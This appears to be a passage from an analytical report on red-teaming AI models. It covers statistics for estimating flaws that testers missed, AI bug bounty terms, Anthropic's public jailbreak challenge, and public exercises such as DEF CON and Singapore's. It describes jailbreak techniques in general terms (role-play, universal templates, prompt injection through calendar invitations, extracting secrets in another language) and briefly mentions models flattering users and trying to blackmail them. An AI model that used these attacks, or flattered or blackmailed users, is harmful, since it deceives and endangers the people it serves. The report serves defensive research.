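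A less drastic correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ measures how similar results are within a group. Participants in the injection contest averaged 585 attempts each. If ρ were only 0.01, their 271,588 attempts would carry about as much information as 40,000 independent ones. That number would be lower still because some participants made far more attempts than others.

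### Successful attacks and distinct flaws

Whether the contest data show diminishing returns depends on what one counts. Successful attacks in the injection contest rose steadily to the end, as if the supply of flaws were endless. But if a flaw means one scenario in which a particular model fails, the top five participants in the spring contest had apparently found them all. They had broken every combination of model and scenario that counted, so additional testers had nothing left to find.

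Neither count is much use to a developer, who wants to know how many different weaknesses to repair. Testers can keep producing successful attacks at a steady rate long after they have stopped finding new weaknesses, just as ecologists can keep trapping animals long after they have stopped seeing new species.

One attack template from the spring contest shows how much the two counts can differ. The attacker only had to fill in the harmful request. The template worked for 45% to 58% of the behaviours tested on three of Google's Gemini models, and for 33% on models from Cohere and Meta. If someone used it in all 44 scenarios, it could add 20 or more successes for a single Gemini model, though a developer might reasonably treat them as one flaw.

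We can make a very rough estimate of what participants in the injection contest missed from the five groups of near-identical attacks that Dziemian and colleagues identified. Four of the groups each came from one person and the fifth came from nine people, so f1 is 4 and f2 is 0. With 13 discoveries in all, the form of Chao1 used when f2 is zero adds (12/13) × (4 × 3)/2, or about 5.5, to the five groups observed. Participants may therefore have missed at least as many widely effective techniques as they found. Five groups are far too few for a reliable figure, and participants may have shared ideas. But organisers could make a much better estimate if they recorded how many people independently found each technique, and that estimate would be more useful than another total of successful attacks.

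### When testers can stop

A search has gone on long enough when finding the next new flaw would cost more than fixing it is worth. In the earlier example, the next report had a 15% chance of describing a new flaw. If each report costs $100 to check, the developer spends about $670 on checking for each new flaw, plus any reward. This cost rises as more reports turn out to be duplicates, and the developer can compare it with the damage that an unfound flaw might do. A flaw that could empty a mailbox is worth a longer search than one that produces a rude answer.

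*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this kind of reasoning to fuzzing. At the time, Google's fuzzing service generated about 10 trillion test inputs a day for more than 50 open-source projects. It gave each project roughly the same amount of time, although some searches stopped making progress within hours and others continued for days. Google could use an estimate of the chance of finding something new to decide when to move on to another project. Böhme tested such estimates on six programs and found them reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer concentrated on inputs similar to those that had already found something new.

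The method also works when fuzzing has found no flaws. Testers can treat each path an input takes through the program as a species. An input that exposed a flaw would also be a new species, so the chance that the next input exposes one should be no greater than the chance that it produces any new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) presents this as an upper limit on the remaining risk. A fuzzer can record exactly which path a program has taken, but it is much harder to tell when a language model has done something new.

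Testers of AI models can use a simpler calculation. If none of n independent attempts to make a model misbehave succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. Kaur calculates that a model which gives no harmful answers to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take 2,995 attempts without a failure. Testers can therefore learn something useful about common failures from a few hundred prompts, but very little about rare ones.

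The skill of the testers matters as much as the number of attempts. Kaur measures a failed search by how much more likely it would be with a safe model than with an unsafe one. Suppose a team would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value. Another team might break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because its judges count harmless answers as failures. Five failed searches by the second team would lower the odds slightly less than one failed search by the first. These percentages are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones by first asking testers to attack a model with known flaws. Without such a check, nobody can tell whether testers found nothing because the model was safe or because they lacked skill.

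Even when testers' failure to find flaws is convincing, it covers only the kinds of input they tried. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar test set with about 9,000 questions from real users, and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. Real attacks may look more like the test prompts, but no large public collection of them exists for comparison. The result also applies only to the version that testers attacked and, as with OpenBSD, to the methods they had. An AI developer should expect to search again after every major update and whenever someone publishes a new type of attack.

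## What do AI bug bounties pay for, and what do they leave out?

A developer that expects to search for flaws after every update needs a standing arrangement with testers as well as occasional contests. Several large AI companies now run bounties for this purpose. Most of the money is for attacks that harm a user or the company, such as planted instructions that make an agent leak someone's email. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for jailbreaks, but only when a tester they have approved finds a universal one on a dangerous subject.

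### From application to payment

OpenAI's biology bounty shows how a company can pay for jailbreaks without inviting thousands of reports it can't judge. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biosafety questions its safeguards were supposed to block.

OpenAI invited biology red teamers it already trusted, and others could apply until June 22. Those it accepted joined a private bounty platform and could attack GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding app. The prompt had to work in a new chat with no earlier messages and get all five answers without triggering OpenAI's moderation.

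These conditions avoid some of the usual difficulties with AI flaws. The list of questions defines what the model must not answer, the clean chat makes an attempt easier to repeat, and the model being tested is known. But a prompt that works once may fail the next time, and the published terms set no minimum success rate.

The $25,000 was for the first true universal jailbreak. OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success, at its own discretion, so a tester who succeeded a day after the winner had no guaranteed payment. A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, reply, finding and communication with the company. If OpenAI rejected an entry, the tester couldn't publish it to dispute the decision.

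An earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), had ten questions on biology and chemistry, while the 2026 round had five. A prompt with an independent 80% chance on each question would get through all ten 11% of the time and all five 33% of the time, though the new questions may have been harder. In the earlier round, OpenAI also promised $10,000 to the first team that answered every question using several prompts. The 2026 terms left any award for such results to OpenAI's discretion.

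In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, already have a ChatGPT account, and sign an NDA. It started with GPT-5.6 and will move on to later models.

### What the other programmes buy

OpenAI (2026) launched its public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that could cause real harm even if they don't count as security vulnerabilities. It excluded jailbreaks. The programme mainly covers agents, including cases where an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent. These hijackings must be reproducible at least half the time. OpenAI also pays for leaks of its confidential information and for ways around its account bans. At launch, the top reward was $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn it, a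 tester had to report a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend a way to deal with it.

Google makes a similar distinction. Its AI programme, launched in October 2025, does not cover prompt injections or jailbreaks in themselves (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*), but it does cover attacks that change a victim's account or leak private data, including those that use prompt injection. A calendar invitation that makes the recipient's assistant do something harmful could therefore earn a reward, while persuading Google's chatbot to say something forbidden would not. Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that alters a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search, and up to $15,000 for one in a less important product. Bonuses can bring the total to $30,000 (McDade, 2025, *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program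 With Payouts Up To $30,000*).

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is closer to OpenAI's biology bounty. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats, so a second tester with a different method can also earn money. The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Accepted testers get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with its current safeguards.

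| Programme and date of terms | What it pays for | Top reward | Who may join | What testers may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its biology challenge | $50,000 | Approved applicants | No findings, under the NDA |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Anyone eligible, through Bugcrowd | Same basic rules as the security bounty |
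| OpenAI security bounty (November 2026) | Security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's products | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone eligible, through Bugcrowd | Details after a fix, on a timetable agreed with OpenAI |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty (current) | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological information | $35,000 | Approved applicants, through HackerOne | That the programme exists and that they take part; anything else needs permission |
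| Google AI programme (October 2025) | Attacks that alter accounts, leak data or steal a model, among others | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Anyone eligible | Findings, after giving Google reasonable time to fix them |

OpenAI pays far more for conventional security flaws. In March 2025 it raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 (ITPro, *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*). In November 2026 it raised the rewards for less exceptional finds (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, and an ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. OpenAI also added bonuses for well-documented reports, loyal testers and work on newly launched features. The new ranges apply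 to reports still awaiting a reward, and OpenAI is topping up rewards from the previous 30 days.

OpenAI's staff can move a report between the safety and security programmes. Because the two programmes pay differently, which one handles the report may matter more to the finder than how severe the staff think the flaw is.

### Anthropic's public test

Anthropic opened the best-documented test of a jailbreak bounty to the public in February 2025. The test targeted its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. Anthropic trains these filters on examples in many languages and styles, which it generates from written rules about what the model may discuss.

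The filters had done well in earlier tests. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of Anthropic's research, describes a private trial in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. In a separate test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, the filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. With the filters, the system wrongly refused an additional 0.38% of harmless requests and needed 23.7% more computing power, as The Decoder also reported.

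The public test ran from February 3 to 10 and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four teams then did. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a jailbreak that HackerOne calls borderline universal, and the other two used several different jailbreaks. Anthropic had advertised $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first person to pass all the levels with different jailbreaks, but it paid the four teams $55,000 in total.

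The public found the kind of flaw that the private testers had missed. This is an imperfect comparison of open and closed testing, because the private testers attacked a prototype and had to get answers to ten questions instead of eight. Still, it shows that a failed search can prove little, even after 3,000 hours.

Willison criticised the private trial for seeking only a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. The $10,000 prize in the public test partly addressed this objection. A universal jailbreak still deserves a higher reward, because someone with no skill could copy it and use it for almost any question. But an expert attacker who wants an answer to one question needs only a jailbreak that works on that question.

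Afterwards, Anthropic paid more but let fewer people take part. The top reward for a universal jailbreak had been $15,000 in August 2024, when Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced an invitation-only scheme for testing unreleased safeguards. It was $25,000 in a programme that began in May 2025, according to a Future of Life Institute comparison of developers, and is now $35,000. Testers can now attack the filters that protect Anthropic's released models at any time, but they have to apply and sign an NDA.

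### What 264 companies' policies cover

Most companies that sell AI products don't run bug bounties. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, researchers at the University of Edinburgh identified 264 of these companies from product lists by the market analyst Gartner. They then checked bounty platforms, company websites and search engines for each company's policy on reporting flaws. About 40% of the companies ran bounties, 16% had a disclosure policy but paid nothing, 8% gave only a security contact, and 36% had no public way to report a flaw.

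The researchers then read the 168 policies they had found and compared how the 48 that mentioned AI treated different problems. The table gives the number of times that policies accepted or excluded some of them:

| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around limits on what a user may do | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
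| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucinations) | 1 | 6 |

Companies were much more willing to accept reports that described a security breach than reports that described bad content. Of the 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same pay scale as for other software, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional one.

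These counts are small, and a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. For example, the coding company Cursor had no AI rules in its policy but had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code. The researchers couldn't see the terms of private programmes, and their data end in August 2025. OpenAI was still sending reports of AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing then. Its public safety bounty and Google's current AI programme both started later.

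The researchers also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported AI incidents. Discrimination, offensive content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The 41% figure may be too high, because journalists are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a security flaw that a company quietly fixes.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks and harmful content

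Eight companies said in their policies that such reports don't demonstrate enough harm, which was the most common explanation. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said they couldn't reliably reproduce the problem. Four accepted the risk because it was low, and two said they had no way to patch the problem.

In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google's Brown and Jaycox (2024) give three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, so its effect on other users is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but it's hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so a complete fix may be impossible.

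The argument about sessions holds when a user tricks a chatbot into being rude, but not when the answer helps the user hurt someone else, since the victim of a biological weapon took no part in the chat. Duplicates are a real difficulty, but the biology bounties reduce it by asking for universal jailbreaks and paying only for the first or for new ones. OpenAI made a version of the third argument in 2023. According to TechTarget, OpenAI wrote on its bounty page that safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That is a good reason not to pay for every rewording of a jailbreak, but a weaker reason to ignore a new method that works on many questions, because knowing about it could still help a developer improve its filters.

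Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* say that, for abuse in general, a company often shouldn't disable a useful feature just because someone can misuse it. The Edinburgh researchers compare AI models to spell-checkers, which nobody expects to stop working on abusive letters. The comparison works for insults that a user could have written alone, but an AI model might also teach its user something dangerous, which a spell-checker doesn't do.

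In October 2025 Google gave a more practical reason. It thinks users should report bad content through the buttons in its products, because those reports can include the model, the context and other details that reviewers need. Brown and Jaycox had described this need, saying that even with a clear report and a video, Google's staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a problem. The staff couldn't tell whether the tester was wrong, they were making a mistake themselves, or the flaw appeared only once in a hundred attempts.

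### Disputes over scope, pay and secrecy

Critics accept some of these reasons but think companies have made the scope of their bounties too narrow. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the time of the GPT-5.5 bounty, argues that all the large developers should pay for any flaw that could do substantial harm, unless the user is clearly to blame. That would include dangerous information from a jailbreak and attempts by a model to blackmail its users. The companies' best reply is that with a narrow scope, testers know what will count and the number of reports stays manageable. Reviewing capacity is a constraint even for conventional software, and SecurityWeek reports that Google has temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty.

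The post particularly objects to OpenAI's requirement that an agent hijack be reproducible half the time. An injection that works one time in ten would miss that threshold, but it could do a lot of damage if an attacker sent it to many agents. However, OpenAI's detailed rules, which the post quotes, allow for less reliable attacks with serious effects if the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke. Ten successes in 100 attempts should be enough, and OpenAI could set the reward according to the likely damage.

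Pay is harder to judge from outside. When the author checked, OpenAI had rewarded only six reports through its safety bounty, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250. That was also the minimum, so every payment in those months must have been $250. The author suspects that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but thinks it possible that few people knew about the bounty or that the company was keeping costs down. According to the post, the programme began in July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it publicly, so it may have had few testers for much of that time.

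Jailbreak bounties have much larger rewards, but most testers never receive one. Nobody won the full $15,000 in Anthropic's private trial, and if someone had, it would have come to less than $5 for each hour the participants worked. A high reward for the first success gets the developer a lot of unpaid searching, but it is a poor way for testers to earn a living. Paying for partial results or well-documented failed searches would spread the money more fairly, though reviewers would have to check more work and some people would claim for hours they hadn't spent.

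Secrecy rules differ between companies. Google requires testers to give it time to fix a flaw but otherwise lets them publish, or as Brown and Jaycox put it, "We buy bugs, not silence." OpenAI (2025) also follows coordinated disclosure for security vulnerabilities, and it credits finders who ask for it. Anthropic's jailbreak testers may not reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has dealt with it. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit, for purposes such as safety research, without owing them anything more.

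Companies have a strong reason to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret. A universal jailbreak for biology is dangerous while it works, and even after a company fixes the weakness, the jailbreak might still work on another company's model or with a few words changed. Google avoids this problem by not buying jailbreaks. But the danger doesn't justify hiding how many universal jailbreaks testers have found or how long each took to fix. Those numbers would be of little use to an attacker, and Anthropic disclosed how many teams had beaten its filters in February 2025.

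Critics also want to know why companies accept some reports and reject others. The forum post calls for real examples of both, with the reasons and the amounts paid, so that testers don't waste time on flaws that won't qualify. Companies can fairly object that detailed examples might expose flaws they haven't fixed. Totals are safer to publish. Google, for example, said that in its first year of AI bounties it received over 140 reports, made changes in response to about one in six, and paid more than $50,000. But totals don't show whether a particular rejection was fair. To check that, a company could let an outside reviewer who has signed the same NDA examine a sample of the rejected reports.

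## Who decides what counts as a flaw, and can the public find harms that experts miss?

An outside reviewer of rejected reports would still need a standard for what counts as a flaw, and reasonable people often disagree about that. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives an example. IMDA, the agency that develops and regulates Singapore's digital economy, ran the exercise in late 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. One prompt concerned a man from the Indian state of Bihar looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. The tester flagged the answer for leaving out the rest of India. IMDA thought it might be unfair to penalise the model, since many people in India look for a partner from their own region and culture.

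A security-style pass-or-fail test wouldn't settle whether the model should suggest Bihar, because the same answer might suit one Bihari man and annoy another. Repeating the prompt would show only how often the model suggests it.

In other cases, testing can settle part of the argument. A tester in Singapore asked for a dialogue between three prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which matched local racial stereotypes. Someone from another country could easily have missed this. But a model that assigned one name from each group at random would produce the same combination one time in six. Generating fifty dialogues would show whether the model favours the stereotype. People would still have to decide how much that matters in fiction.

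The choice of judges also affects the results. In the in-person part of the exercise, judges accepted 49.2% of the English answers that testers flagged and 67.2% of those in regional languages. Staff connected with IMDA marked the English answers, while an annotator from each country marked the regional-language ones. IMDA takes the gap as a sign, though not proof, that models' safeguards are weaker in languages other than English, but some of it may come from stricter marking in English.

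### The DEF CON exercises

The organisers of the first large public test of chatbots, at DEF CON in August 2023, set the tasks in advance. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models on 21 topics, including misinformation, human rights and cybersecurity. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' summary of the results.

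Participants found it hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them say false things, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. The most successful methods looked like ordinary use. People asked the model to play a role or write a story, or they spoke with authority about a subject until it agreed with them. The organisers concluded that users could do the same by accident if they mentioned their preferences or personal details, and get the answer they wanted to hear. This warning was published the year before OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

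The exercise was much less useful for comparing companies. The data the organisers analysed did not show which company's model gave each answer. Some companies had also supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra safeguards.

In 2024 the organisers tested one model and let participants decide what to look for. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people examined OLMo, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter meant to block harmful requests and answers. A flaw was any unexpected behaviour outside the purpose stated in OLMo's *model card*, a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers deliberately made claims in the card that no model could meet.

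Participants had to report something important, support it with evidence and show that it contradicted the model card. Because a model's answers vary, they also had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, according to *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

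The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed one example of a known kind of failure instead of a systematic problem. This frustrated participants who were used to software security, where a single working attack is enough. One security engineer kept submitting individual jailbreaks, which the judges rejected. During the first day, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. So many people sent in jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying for them that evening. The engineer complained again, but went on to win two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the $50 payments.

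Another participant, with a background in policy research and in testing neural networks, noticed that the card seemed to support using OLMo for legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The judges accepted the report and changed the card to rule out legal advice.

A weakness of judging a model by its stated purpose is that a developer can get rid of a flaw by editing a document. OLMo would presumably still have given legal advice after its documentation changed. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new wording makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistake of lawyers who filed court papers containing cases invented by chatbots. That seems optimistic, because the warning helps only people who read it, and other documentation for OLMo had already ruled out legal advice.

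Developers usually present a model as suitable for almost anything, then rule out uses one by one as problems appear. McGregor and colleagues would have developers also list the uses they have evidence for, and would treat all others as unsupported. This would give testers a clearer standard. But a developer could list very few uses and still sell the model to everyone, leaving most real problems outside the definition of a flaw. The broader definition in FLARE-AI, which also covers unwritten policies, would prevent this but lead to more arguments about individual reports.

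A model card doesn't settle those arguments either. The judges still had to decide whether an answer was harmful, which sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, or on the country, since some depictions of religious figures are taboo in one place and welcome in another. While reading the reports, the judges also discovered that the organisers had connected the filter, WildGuard, to OLMo in an unusually permissive way. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent OLMo an instruction to refuse, but OLMo could still answer. Some of the reported failures therefore came from this connection, which participants couldn't see.

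The judges could consult legal and other specialists, but think they coped partly because the hackers had such similar backgrounds. A more varied public would submit reports on medicine, law and local customs, and a developer would need judges who understood those subjects. McGregor and colleagues advise developers to prohibit any use if they can't judge reports about it.

### Public exercises beyond the hacker community

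*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises that tried to reach other people. The first was part of a pilot that the standards agency NIST ran in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could take part online, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser make mistakes, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. They aimed to produce as many violations as possible from three models.

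The second took place that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. The organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers in the NIST pilot and split them into two teams, which attacked office software from four companies or other owners who had applied to take part. The testers looked for six types of risk from a NIST list and also had to assess whether the list was useful.

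In the third exercise, Singapore's IMDA brought together 54 specialists from nine countries, in subjects such as linguistics and sociology, to test four models in person. Later, 308 people from seven countries took part online. Testers had to behave like ordinary users instead of attackers. A biased answer earned three points if it took one prompt, two if it took two and one if it took three, with bonuses for covering several types of bias and for finding many examples of one type. In the in-person exercise, 86.1% of the accepted answers had taken only one prompt. IMDA presents this as evidence that bias is easy to produce, which may well be true, but the scoring also gave testers a good reason to stick to single prompts.

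Kennedy and colleagues believe that exercises like these improve *coverage*, the share of a system's possible harms that testers examine. They think company teams are too uniform and rely too much on the company's own categories of harm. The argument is plausible, but they give no figures for coverage and do not compare the public testers with a company's team. Some of them work for Humane Intelligence or IMDA, which organised the exercises.

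In the Singapore results, IMDA sorted the answers into four types of bias and a fifth category for problems unique to one country, such as caste in India. In regional languages, judges accepted 77.3% of flagged answers in the fifth category, the highest share of any category. In English, they accepted 44.3%, the lowest share of any category. Local testers found problems that a standard list would have left out, but these percentages don't measure how many others the testers missed. Nor do they measure how often models give biased answers, because testers flagged only the answers they thought were biased.

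In 2026 Singapore repeated the exercise with a target that was easier to judge. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract secret text from simulated apps. One participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to extract an app's secret in English, but the same app revealed it after one simple question in Khmer. Nobody has to debate culture to decide whether an app revealed its secret, but an exercise of this kind can find only harms that organisers can turn into a hidden piece of text.

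| Exercise | Participants | Target | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 visitors | Eight models | Completing a set task |
| DEF CON 2024 | 495 visitors | OLMo with a filter | Showing that the system contradicted its model card |
| NIST pilot, 2024 | 457 adults living in the US | Three models | Causing a failure in one of three set scenarios |
| CAMLIS 2024 | Testers chosen from the NIST pilot's top 30 | Office software from four owners | Producing one of six listed types of risk |
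| Singapore 2024 | 54 invited specialists and 308 people online | Four models | Getting a biased answer that an annotator accepted |
| Singapore 2026 | Over 80 people from 14 countries | Simulated apps | Extracting a secret |

### How instructions shape the search

The organisers of all these exercises told people what to look for, in varying detail. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, examined how much such instructions matter. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automated attacks. Some instructions did little more than tell testers to make the AI behave badly, while others divided a single risk into detailed categories. The researchers found 13 ways the instructions and their settings differed, including length, examples, definitions of harm and the expertise required.

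They then ran a simulation with AI attackers instead of people. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises, including Gray Swan's contests, and had a language model rewrite each one for three types of harm: physical, psychological and loss of autonomy. Each type had a general, a narrower and a very specific version, which made 45 sets of instructions in total. For each set, one AI model wrote 100 attacks and tried them on five other or similar models, refining them as it went. Another model judged the answers. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

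| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| General, narrower or very specific harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The effect of specific instructions depended on the harm. Naming a very specific psychological harm raised attackers' success rate from 20.7% to 22.7%, while naming a very specific harm to autonomy lowered it from 19.2% to 15.3%. Specific instructions can help attackers focus, but they can also direct them to the subjects with the strongest safeguards.

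Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the type of harm alters the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the model under attack. These would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The type of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the model, though neither mattered a great deal. Together, the features in the table explained only about 6% of the variation in results.

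The findings about examples and definitions are weaker than they may seem from the 20,812 attacks, because they rest on only five original texts. Each text either had examples or didn't, and rewriting preserved this, so texts with examples may have worked better for some other reason. The results for the type and specificity of harm are more reliable because the researchers varied these themselves. The main patterns also appeared when they used a stronger model as the attacker or the target.

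Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". Their simulation measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm the attackers found, so it supports this conclusion only indirectly. But the basic point is fairly clear without a simulation, because organisers who ask a thousand people about physical harm will learn very little about bad legal advice, whatever countries or professions those people come from.

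It is uncertain whether human testers would respond to instructions in the same way. Copies of one AI model may react more uniformly than a crowd of people, some of whom will misunderstand or ignore the instructions. Vague instructions don't guarantee variety either. At DEF CON 2024, the organisers gave little direction and the model card covered all common uses, but most participants tried to get past the filter, as might be expected of hackers.

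An organiser who claims that a crowd is diverse should show that the crowd reported diverse harms, not just list the participants' countries and jobs. Organisers could also test the effect of their own instructions by giving half the participants a list of harms, letting the other half decide what to look for, and comparing what each half found. At the very least, they should publish the instructions or describe them in detail, because otherwise readers can't tell whether testers looked for a harm and found no examples or never looked for it.

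### Theatre, volunteers and the agenda

Some critics suspect red teaming is a performance that makes companies look responsible. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), an earlier paper led by Feffer, asked in its subtitle whether the practice was a "silver bullet or security theater". The question mattered because governments had begun to rely on red teaming. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, mentioned it eight times.

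A fair way to judge an exercise is by what changed afterwards. The 2023 DEF CON event produced a large public dataset and some sensible general findings, but the data left out the companies' names, so outsiders couldn't check whether any of them had fixed anything. That makes the charge of theatre hard to dismiss. The charge fits the 2024 event less well, because participants found jailbreaks that OLMo's developers hadn't accounted for. The developers changed the model card during the event and planned to use the reports in the next versions of the model and the filter. Singapore is using its results to build automatic tests for bias.

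Another objection is that volunteers don't represent the public. Visitors to a hacker convention don't, although one of the organisers flew in 220 students from 18 states in 2023, according to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. That was about a tenth of the participants. The NIST pilot was open to every adult in the country but attracted only people who had heard of it and had time to spare. Singapore's 54 specialists averaged six per country, which is very few for China or India.

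Testers don't need to represent the public to find flaws, because one person with the right background can find a problem that affects millions. But an unrepresentative group can't show how common the problem is. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) recommend red teaming to find failures, then field tests, which follow people's normal use of a system, to learn how often those failures happen.

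Representation matters most when people have to judge what is harmful. The tester who flagged the answer about Bihar had as much right to an opinion as IMDA, but neither can speak for everyone in the state. Humane Intelligence and its partners defended the 2023 event as a step towards democratic control of AI, but even a few thousand volunteers have no democratic mandate, and the organisers usually choose the judges. Organisers could at least have several local people judge each disputed answer and publish how they split, instead of marking it as a pass or a fail.

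The organisers also set most of the agenda. They based the 2023 tasks on a White House document about people's rights, and companies were among the partners who helped to design the event. Singapore started with nine kinds of bias, drawn largely from an American test. The organisers had practical reasons for this, since nobody can score or compare results without some common tasks. Participants did have some influence. In Singapore, they voted on which kinds of bias mattered most in their countries, the Indian group added caste, and the Vietnamese group pointed out that age prejudice in Vietnam is mostly directed at the young. At CAMLIS, testers could criticise the list of risks itself. But the organisers still decided what to do with the suggestions.

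### Do non-experts find what experts miss?

None of these exercises shows that non-experts found harms that experts had missed. To show that, organisers would need to have both groups test the same system, or at least know what the experts had already found.

Singapore came closest to comparing specialists with the public. Judges accepted similar shares of the answers each group flagged, 60% for the 54 invited specialists and 61% for the 308 people online. But the specialists averaged 25 accepted answers each in a half-day contest, while the online participants averaged six over 12 days. IMDA doesn't say whether the online group found different kinds of bias, or how many of the online participants were also specialists.

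The best individual finds also came from people with relevant experience. The participant who noticed the problem with legal advice had tested neural networks before. The 2024 prize for the best single submission went to a research fellow at CSET, who describes the experience in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

Whether the public can find harms that experts miss depends largely on what "expert" means. Most of Singapore's specialists had no expertise in AI, but they knew which names, idioms and insults mattered in their countries. Thai testers, for example, gave a model a false and insulting explanation of a proverb about older women, and the model repeated it. An AI engineer who didn't speak Thai would have had no reason to object. There is therefore much better evidence for bringing in people with different knowledge than for bringing in people with no particular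 knowledge.

A developer could test fairly cheaply whether the general public finds flaws that experts miss. Before a public exercise, it would give an independent referee a sealed list of the flaws its staff and contractors had found. Afterwards, the referee would count the valid public reports of flaws not on the list and record who had made them.

### Inviting specialists instead

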